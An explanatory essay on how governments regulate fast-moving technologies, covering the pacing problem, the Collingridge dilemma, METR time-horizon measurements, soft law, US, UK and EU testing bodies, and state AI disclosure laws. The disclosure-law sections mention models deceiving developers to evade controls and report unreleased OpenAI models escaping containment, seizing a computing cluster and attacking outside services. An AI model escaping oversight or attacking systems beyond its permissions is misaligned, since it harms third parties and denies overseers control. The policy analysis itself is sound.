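# Why governments find it hard to regulate fast-moving technologies, including AI that could improve itself

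## What regulating a fast-moving technology involves

Regulation is a government's use of binding rules to control how people and companies make, sell or use something. In everyday speech, "the rules" for a technology can mean several things. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An agency rule is also binding, but a government agency writes it under powers granted by a statute. A technical standard is a specification, usually from an industry or professional body, that companies follow by choice unless a law or contract requires it. Voluntary guidance is official advice with no penalty for ignoring it.

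American car safety uses all four forms. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966 and left the technical details to the executive branch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that now does this work, sets the maximum stopping distance for new cars by rule. SAE International, an engineers' association, wrote the 0-to-5 scale that carmakers use to describe how far a vehicle drives itself. In 2017, NHTSA also published voluntary guidance on automated driving. The forms can be combined, as in the European Union's AI Act, under which a company that follows an officially recognized European standard is legally presumed to have met the requirement behind it.

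The work behind any of these is much the same for brakes, medicines or AI. A government has to:

1. Decide when to act. Early on it knows little about the harms, and later the technology is hard to change (the Collingridge dilemma).
2. Find staff who understand the technology, and get hold of information that often only its makers have.
3. Pass a law.
4. Write detailed rules under that law, in a form that survives if a company sues.
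5. Define which products, companies or uses the rules cover.
6. Keep the rules valid when makers change a product that the government has already approved.
7. Intervene at once if something goes wrong before the ordinary procedure can finish.

Governments do not always do these jobs in the same order. Definitions are often part of the statute, and an emergency may come before there is much law on the technology. But each job takes time, and the technology may change while officials are working on it.

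### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made a strong version of this claim in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technologies are developing ever faster while the legal system is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures often gridlocked, rulemaking bound by long procedures, and court cases moving slowly. As a result, he argued, some problems are governed by increasingly outdated rules, and others have no meaningful oversight.

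In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that a smoggy area's duties depended on how far it exceeded the ozone limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed both the limit and the way of measuring it in 1997, the scale of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. Courts have complained about their own slowness. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct toward its competitors in 2001, six years had passed since the events, which the judges said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

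Such cases show that law can lag behind technology, but they don't establish Marchant's bolder claim that the gap is growing. That would require figures for the speed of both. Many exist for technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled roughly every two years for decades. But doubling the transistors doesn't by itself create work for regulators. Slow legal change can also be useful, because people can only plan around rules that stay the same for a while.

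### Four legal problems in place of one lag

Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, criticized the image of a race between law and technology. The image implies that the progress of both can be measured along the same track, and nobody has explained why that should be so. In her analysis, technology matters to law when it lets people do something new. The electric can opener saved time but required no change in the law, whereas in vitro fertilization produced an embryo outside the body, for which existing law had no obvious category. Old law can often be applied well without a rule for the specific technology. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

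Where law does get into trouble, Bennett Moses distinguishes four kinds of it. Sometimes a technology needs a law of its own. Air brakes and automatic couplers could have prevented many deaths among American railroad workers, yet of the 94,787 new freight cars of 1890 only 16,287 had train brakes. Congress made such equipment compulsory in 1893. (Bennett Moses tells this story mainly as one of an old rule gone wrong, so her types overlap. Courts had laid the risk of injury on the worker, which left the railroads with little incentive to buy the brakes.)

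Uncertainty about what existing law means is a separate problem. When a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the woman. An appeals court gave the two joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property and weighed the interests of both sides. Careful drafting prevents some of this uncertainty, for instance by stating whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers roller skates, but it can do little about things nobody has yet imagined.

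Rules may also turn out to cover too much or too little. American courts used to accept a business record without its author's testimony only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers overwrite their entries, so a company could bring only a printout to court, usually one it had made for the trial. The rule therefore excluded ordinary company records, and many courts changed it to let them in.

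A rule can also become obsolete. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, where the Act did almost nothing for them.

Bennett Moses shows the limits of a popular remedy, which is to write laws that name no technology. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favors one device. A law that requires every car to stop within a set distance treats all the braking systems now on sale equally, but it would exclude a future car that brakes badly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The only wording that could cover every invention would be something like "all must act so as to preserve human life", and no engineer could design a car from that. She therefore looks to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the law.

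Much of the claim that regulation lags behind technology still holds, but it depends on how quickly a particular institution can fix a particular gap or flaw in the law. Some rules are vague or badly aimed even where no technology has changed, and the fault lies with whoever wrote them. When the technology changes later, the people who wrote the rules may have made no mistake, and the complaint is that someone was slow to fix them. Institutions also differ in what they can fix. A court can decide what to do with frozen embryos, but it can't set up an inspectorate for railroad brakes. If a technology keeps giving people new things to do, more fixes are needed at once. Whether governments are too slow therefore has to be checked separately for each fix.

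### How fast AI moves

For AI, a measure called the time horizon suits this way of thinking better than transistor counts because it tracks what the systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines it as the length of the tasks a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

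METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work through a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times it falls back on estimates. A model with suitable software tools then attempts each task in six independent runs. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human a time *t* is

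$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, not how long it works. On tasks that it completes, the model is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

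METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes. The best public models had reached about an hour by March 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than five hours at the end of that year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had first estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

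Doubling every 3.6 months means a roughly tenfold rise in a year and a hundredfold rise in two. Suppose an agency starts writing a rule when the best models can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, and publishes it two years later. If the trend held, the best models could by then do tasks that take a person more than a year of work. Nobody has measured models on tasks nearly that long, and the trend may change.

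The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than their absolute levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, but the public data don't allow a test of this. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which also suggests that the levels are uncertain, and it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more.

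Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress up to early 2025 somewhat less impressive, but the growth since then has been beyond this easier range.

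The larger reservation is that most of the tasks are self-contained software problems with an answer that a program can check. METR compares models on them with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

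Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His METR figures are projections from a separate index of model capability, so they are stronger evidence against careless extrapolation than against METR's measurements. Still, a regulator who took a horizon of "27 hours" to mean "can replace an employee for three days" would be badly misled. The chart is a better guide in the fields METR tests most, which include breaking into computer systems and building AI, two of the things governments have most reason to watch.

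### Terms for AI that builds AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, so a model can stop being one without changing, once better models are developed. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for example 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. Internal deployment means a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it to the public. For example, a company may use a model to write its software for months before any customer sees the model.

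Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It becomes recursive self-improvement if AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. People call the process "full" when humans have little part in each round. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labor. That labor adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. The greater effort then yields a more capable model. The loop speeds up only if enough of the gain carries through all three steps. It could stall at the second, for instance, if there were plenty of AI researchers but too few chips for their experiments. So even a laboratory that had automated all its research would not necessarily see runaway progress. Whether AI is already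 speeding up its own development is a separate empirical question.

When AI improves itself, ordinarily one model helps to design, train and test its successor, which is a separate model with its own parameters (the numbers that training sets). The older model stays as it was. By contrast, if a deployed model goes on learning, its own parameters keep changing in response to the inputs it receives. A government could test each successor if it knew that the model existed, but it may not know about models that developers use only internally. With a model that keeps learning, officials may know which product they are dealing with and still have out-of-date test results, because the model people are using in June is not quite the same as the one that passed in January.

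## Deciding when to act

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that regulates a new technology early has to guess what will go wrong. If it waits until the harm is obvious, people and companies already depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his summary that early on "not enough can be known" about the harms to justify control, and later "control has become costly and slow". Later control is difficult partly for political reasons, because a widely used technology has owners, workers and customers who will defend it.

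Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. A choice is easy to correct if mistakes show up quickly and the remedy is cheap (he called the price of the remedy the "control cost"). A plan to build many small power stations is easier to correct than a plan to build a few very large ones, because a country can stop building small stations as soon as demand falls short of the forecast. The drawback is that large plants may produce cheaper electricity once they run. When nobody can predict the control cost, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that a wrong choice wastes less money.

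This advice suits a state that builds its own power stations better than one that regulates private companies, because those companies choose the technology. But regulators choose their rules, and rules also become entrenched as firms invest in complying with them and agencies set up offices to administer them. A regulator following Collingridge would ask how easily the government could withdraw a rule, as well as how easily society could give up the technology.

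### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new product has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and that in two years everyone will know whether it does. The harm would cost society $10 billion a year until a rule stopped it. The rule would cost $2 billion a year in compliance and lost benefits. If the government waits and the product proves harmful, reversing its adoption will cost an additional one-time $5 billion. If the government acts now, the rule will prevent all of the harm, and the government can repeal it for free in two years if it proves unnecessary.

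After two years both paths lead to the same place: a rule if the harm is real, and no rule if it isn't. So only the first two years and the cost of undoing matter. In billions of dollars, the expected costs are

$$\text{rule now} = 2 \times 2 = 4$$

$$\text{rule in two years} = 0.1 \times (2 \times 10 + 5) = 2.5$$

Waiting is cheaper, even though the harm would cost five times as much as the rule. Acting early becomes cheaper if undoing established use of the technology costs more than $20 billion, but waiting is cheaper again if a needless rule is hard to repeal.

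| Assumption | Rule now | Rule in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing established use costs $5 billion | $4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Undoing established use costs $30 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Undoing established use costs $30 billion, and a needless early rule survives five extra years | $13 billion | $5 billion |

People may therefore agree about how likely the harm is but disagree about when to act, because one thinks the technology will be hard to reverse and another thinks the rule will be. The example also assumes that two years will settle the question. If they don't, the government will have to decide again based on much the same guess, with more established use of the technology to undo.

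### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Recombinant DNA technology joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from a monkey virus with genes from a bacterium. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and the bacterium was related to ones that live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that a microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned Berg to object. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to pause two types of experiment, which *Trust in Science* describes. One type added new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying pieces of DNA. The other linked such pieces to DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory observed the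 pause, although it had no legal force.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Working groups had very little data, but they sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and proposed safety measures to match. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause. The next day, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They banned some experiments and required strict containment for others.

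Fredrickson dates the first substantial loosening of NIH's rules on recombinant DNA to the end of 1978. NIH later exempted whole classes of experiment and gave local bodies more of the supervision. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

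The feared harm did not appear, and the government withdrew most of the rule. Even so, researchers had to argue for new secure laboratories, and towns, states and Congress fought for about five years over whether to restrict the work further. Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that he didn't know whether he would do it again, according to the magazine Distillations.

Early control was unusually easy in this case. NIH could attach its guidelines to grants, the researchers formed a small community, and there was not yet a large industry to defend. Berg himself doubted that the model would work for later disputes, in which people had money at stake or disagreed about ethics. Companies fund frontier AI themselves and compete to build it, so the US government has much less leverage over them. The good outcome may also have involved luck. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological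 Risks* that scientists knew so little in 1975 that their risk assessment may have been closer to a ritual than a sound basis for going ahead.

With chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by contrast, governments acted late. Manufacturers had put these gases in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed in 1974 how they could destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The limits worked, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Even so, the European Environment Agency warned in a 2001 review that the thinner layer would cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years, and no rule made in 2001 could have prevented all of them because some would occur in people already exposed as children.

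It's hard to see what a regulator in the 1940s could have done about CFCs, since nobody knew to look at the ozone layer. Parson finds that most of the worst environmental disputes of the past half century were so difficult because a material people thought harmless did damage in a way nobody had identified. A new technology is much easier to handle when the type of damage is familiar. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before acting, but they knew how to measure exhaust and eventually brought it under control. Parson concludes that the dilemma is real but much less crippling than its starkest version implies. AI, however, is among his harder cases. The term covers many different capabilities, and the danger depends heavily on what people do with them, so experience with one use may reveal little about another.

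In many of the cases that the European Environment Agency reviewed, adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators acted, but the people who could decide either didn't receive it or discounted it. A government that waits to learn more gains little if nobody is ready to use what it learns.

### The case for waiting

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that it said had helped to build itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, responded by asking what governments should do about AI that speeds up AI research. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), he acknowledged that the public was relying mainly on faith in the leading companies. The US had no binding safety or security standards for frontier models, and no testing requirements for systems that other AI systems had engineered.

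He nevertheless opposed writing such standards at that point. He argued that officials could not design standards that would improve on what the companies already did, and that trying would probably make safety and security worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change which standards were technically possible and desirable, so a standard written in early 2026 might require the wrong thing within a year or two.

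Ball states this as a judgment and doesn't test it against past cases. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which also opposes detailed early rules, offers some history. It contrasts the US government's light regulation of the early internet, which Winter and Bullock think has aged well, with the Audio Home Recording Act, a law on digital tape that by their account the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The EU's AI Act, drafted before chatbots spread, may be a more recent example of an early rule that failed to anticipate the technology. These cases show that early rules can fail, but not how often, since nobody has drawn a fair sample of early rules and counted the failures.

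Even so, Ball has identified a gap in the worked example, which assumed that the early rule would prevent all of the harm. If undoing established use costs $30 billion, a rule that costs $4 billion must prevent at least 80% of the expected loss to be worth adopting now. If the rule makes safety worse, as Ball expects, no probability of harm can justify it. The argument depends on whether officials can write a rule that works, which is a different question from whether the danger is real.

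One reply is that delay is itself a choice. While the government waits, companies decide how much testing and security is enough, and their customers come to depend on the products. Ball's reasons for waiting also have no natural end. If better AI next year will make better standards possible, the same will probably be true the year after. At the pace METR has measured, some of what officials learned in the first year of a two-year wait would concern models that nobody used any more. (Ball doesn't propose to do nothing. He supports the new state laws that make large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and he wants private bodies to check that the companies do what they publish.)

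The other reply concerns irreversible harms. Parson accepts that regulation often arrives late and catches up, but he counts that as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. Where the stakes are high and waiting is too dangerous, he thinks governments should be more willing to adopt controls before they know the right terms, as long as they can later tighten, loosen or redirect those controls. He concedes that this would move some power from elected legislatures to technical experts.

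Some advocates of precaution argue that even a very small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions in democracies might not reduce that chance, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research. They add that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Irreversible harm remains serious, but given these objections, people who want a rule have to show that it would make the harm less likely.

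### Voluntary guidance

Governments without a binding rule can still use "soft law", which covers guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that can create obligations but that no court enforces directly. Marchant, who argued that law is falling ever further behind technology, defends soft law in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Officials can issue guidance quickly, try it out and drop it if it fails, and it can apply across borders. Binding law may take a very long time. Marchant recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

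His own data also show the weakness. He and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programs for AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. Soft-law programs that work tend to be enforced indirectly. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists show they followed the agreed standards. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and a court may treat a well-established principle as the standard of reasonable care.

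Such pressure works best when compliance costs little or improves a company's reputation. Marchant expects less compliance with AI guidelines that cut into profits, such as a promise not to deploy ways of manipulating people. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that a safety agreement among companies may be technically better than anything a government could write, but the group has no legal power over a member that leaves when billions of dollars are at stake. The scientists who paused their experiments in 1974 had much less temptation to break their agreement.

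A legislature can turn a voluntary promise into a duty without settling what the promise means. OpenAI had voluntarily published a safety policy for more than two years before a California law, SB 53, required the company to follow it. Within 24 hours of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, an advocacy group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Ball took no side, but he observed that the policy was bound to contain ambiguities and that no trusted institution existed to resolve them.

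### Building powers before using them

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a different middle course, which they call "radical optionality". They argue that a government should avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They assume that AI might, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can yet say what such systems will do, and that capable institutions take years to build. If so, a government that starts to prepare only once the danger is unmistakable will be too late to respond well.

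Most of the proposed measures concern information and expertise. Developers would report test results and security measures to a government office, and publish whatever they could without giving away secrets. Employees who warned that office of a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Governments would also hire more experts than they currently need, test models themselves and help companies protect their models from theft. Where binding rules are necessary, the proposal favors ones that an agency can update or that take effect only when a stated condition is met.

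The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on such preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would repay the cost many times over. That follows if one accepts their estimate of the stakes, but it gives little help in choosing between two expensive measures that might each help a little. Their case is stronger for cheap measures. By their account, a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

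In the worked example, preparation would make a later rule more likely to work and could shorten the time between discovering the harm and stopping it. But it would not by itself reduce the $30 billion cost of undoing established use, because the product would keep spreading while officials prepared. Radical optionality therefore addresses Ball's worry about incompetent rules better than the worry about irreversible harm.

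Governments might also misuse what they build. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, and they argue that reporting rules and whistleblower protections are not easily abused. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such measures would cover, endorsed all the recommendations in *Import AI 456* (2026) but was less sure on this point. He wrote that a sufficiently motivated government tends to find a more forceful version of a power than its drafters intended.

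Options can also disappear before governments use them. The Commerce Department abandoned its reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so the government lost a source of information that would have cost companies very little. Even a well-informed government has to decide when to act. Winter and Bullock leave that decision to "the appropriate authorities", who will face the same temptation to discount a warning as the officials in the European Environment Agency's cases.

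## Getting expert staff and inside information

To judge whether an AI model is dangerous, a government needs people who can design a test and interpret the result. It also needs facts that only the developer has, such as which unreleased models the company's staff use and whether those models have evaded its controls. These shortages need different remedies. Higher pay may attract researchers, but it doesn't give them the right to see a company's records. If a law requires companies to report this information, the agency may still have nobody who can assess it.

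### The US testing center in 2026

The federal government tests frontier models mainly through a small center at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" to "Artificial Intelligence" and signed an order on September 29 to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

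Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about one-eighth of the equivalent British institute's budget.

The center also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. In November the head of the parent institute was still running the center as acting director. By then the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

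Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's ties to the White House had also grown closer, with its officials now expected to report informally to an office there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Some observers think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Critics worry that findings the AI industry dislikes could be softened or buried. As long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders have little way to tell which is happening.

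The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give the center 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. That is about $457,000 per person, presumably including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people. IFP cares even more about the center's autonomy than about its funding. It wants the center to have direct access to a senior official, which sounds a little like the White House arrangement. But it also wants the center to stay in the Commerce Department and serve the whole government.

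Congress has moved more cautiously. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in statute and authorize $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

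### The British and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute is a British government research body with a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, which makes it much closer to IFP's proposal than the American center is. But it has no statutory power to demand a model or a document, so it relies on companies agreeing to let it test unreleased models.

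Since August 2026, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission set aside €46.5 million to get the office started and counted more than 125 staff there in 2025. That headcount overstates the office's testing capacity because it includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and because the office also has to help apply the rest of the AI Act and promote European AI.

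Of the three governments, Britain's seems best supplied with technical staff, and the EU has the strongest right to information. Most of the leading companies are in the US, but the US testing center has neither advantage.

### Why governments struggle to hire

Pay is the most obvious reason governments struggle to hire AI experts. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends just under $200,000 a year, while an experienced researcher at a frontier AI company can earn several times that, much of it in shares. The UK institute advertised packages of up to about £145,000 in 2025, which is more than most British civil servants earn but far less than the companies offer. Some people accept the lower salary because they want to work in public service or study models from several companies, but it is harder to fill 184 posts with such people than 20.

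Hiring is also slow. A US federal agency takes about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a new employee who will work with secret intelligence may wait many more months for a security clearance. At the doubling rate METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon of the best models would nearly double in those 100 days. An expert's general knowledge doesn't go out of date that quickly, but some of the tests the agency hired her to run may be too easy by the time she starts.

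Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of candidates. It is a crime for US federal employees to take part in official matters that affect their own finances, unless they have an exemption or waiver. Someone who leaves an AI company with shares in it must usually sell them or stay out of decisions about that company. Selling can be difficult when the shares have no public market, and staying out may mean missing the work the person is best qualified to do. The rule is reasonable, because officials may be lenient with a company that has paid them or might hire them later. But a handful of companies employ most of the people who have recently trained a frontier model, so an agency that rejected everyone with ties to those companies would have few candidates left.

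By the summer of 2026, the center had lost two directors in four months, which probably also discouraged researchers from giving up company salaries to work there.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies to legislators. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 studies on subjects ranging from acid rain to missile defense. It had fewer than 200 staff and in its last years cost about $22 million a year, or over $40 million in today's money.

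Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut the legislature's own spending. They stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied technical issues for Congress, and it closed in September 1995. Critics said that it duplicated the work of other bodies and that its studies, which often took more than a year, could arrive too late for the vote they were meant to inform. Some conservatives also resented its skeptical reports on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but several later attempts to fund it again failed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has since built a technology team that does some of the same work.

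It would be hard to show that closing the office made any particular law worse, but its history suggests that better pay and faster hiring would not be enough to secure expert staff. The office had recruited good people on government salaries for two decades, under a board designed to keep it neutral, and Congress still eliminated it in a single budget. The complaint that its studies were slow also deserves more weight for AI, which changes much faster than acid rain did.

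### What the state laws make companies disclose

Even a well-staffed agency would miss some facts if it only tested the models on sale. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, those filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of the gap in August because Anthropic disclosed it.

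California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law that makes frontier AI companies disclose how they handle such dangers. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act is very similar.

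Companies decide what goes into their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less, because a company that promises less has less to violate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of acting on this incentive. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy, and Calvin says it was the first company to add a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that the company had supported SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

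Neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated AI R&D, such as how much of their research is done by AI systems or how often a person checks the results. A company could comply fully without telling the state that its newest internal model was running most of its experiments.

The two state laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the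 first to judge. The law was written to catch disasters and covers almost no near misses, which are a main source of safety lessons in aviation.

Neither law sets up a procedure for checking that companies follow their frameworks. Early drafts of both required audits, but legislators removed the requirement. Dean Ball notes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the drafts left open who would do the audits, how auditors would qualify and who would judge their work. He thinks removing the requirement was probably right at the time.

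### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI developers to make three kinds of disclosure relevant to internal models, according to IFP's summary. Developers would have to describe in their public frameworks how they review risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use. Finally, they would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

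The first two duties closely resemble what SB 53 already requires. They would mainly send the information to the federal government, which has the intelligence agencies and the testing center, rather than to a state emergency office. The 72-hour deadline would be a larger change from California's, which is normally 15 days (24 hours if people are in imminent danger), though New York also chose 72 hours. A short deadline helps only if the definition covers the right events, and a bill that copied SB 53's definition might still have allowed OpenAI to keep quiet in July.

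Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, covers events more directly relevant to self-improving AI. It would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The government would learn of the capability before it had caused any harm, but officials would then need to know how to respond. If about 20 people had to read such reports from every frontier developer while also testing new models, the government might respond slowly even if companies met the three-day reporting deadline.

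The information shortage also affects who writes the rules. In 2026, Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which later leaked. Mowshowitz describes the bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that was stronger in some respects, weaker in others, and would have overridden much state law. A company knows better than anyone which reports would be informative and which would be burdensome, so its advice is useful. But a legislature without technical staff will struggle to tell when that advice mainly serves the company.

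### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much an outside reviewer can add. It assesses whether Anthropic's models, including one the company had no plans to release, could have caused a catastrophe as of July 15. One part covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low, up from very low in February.

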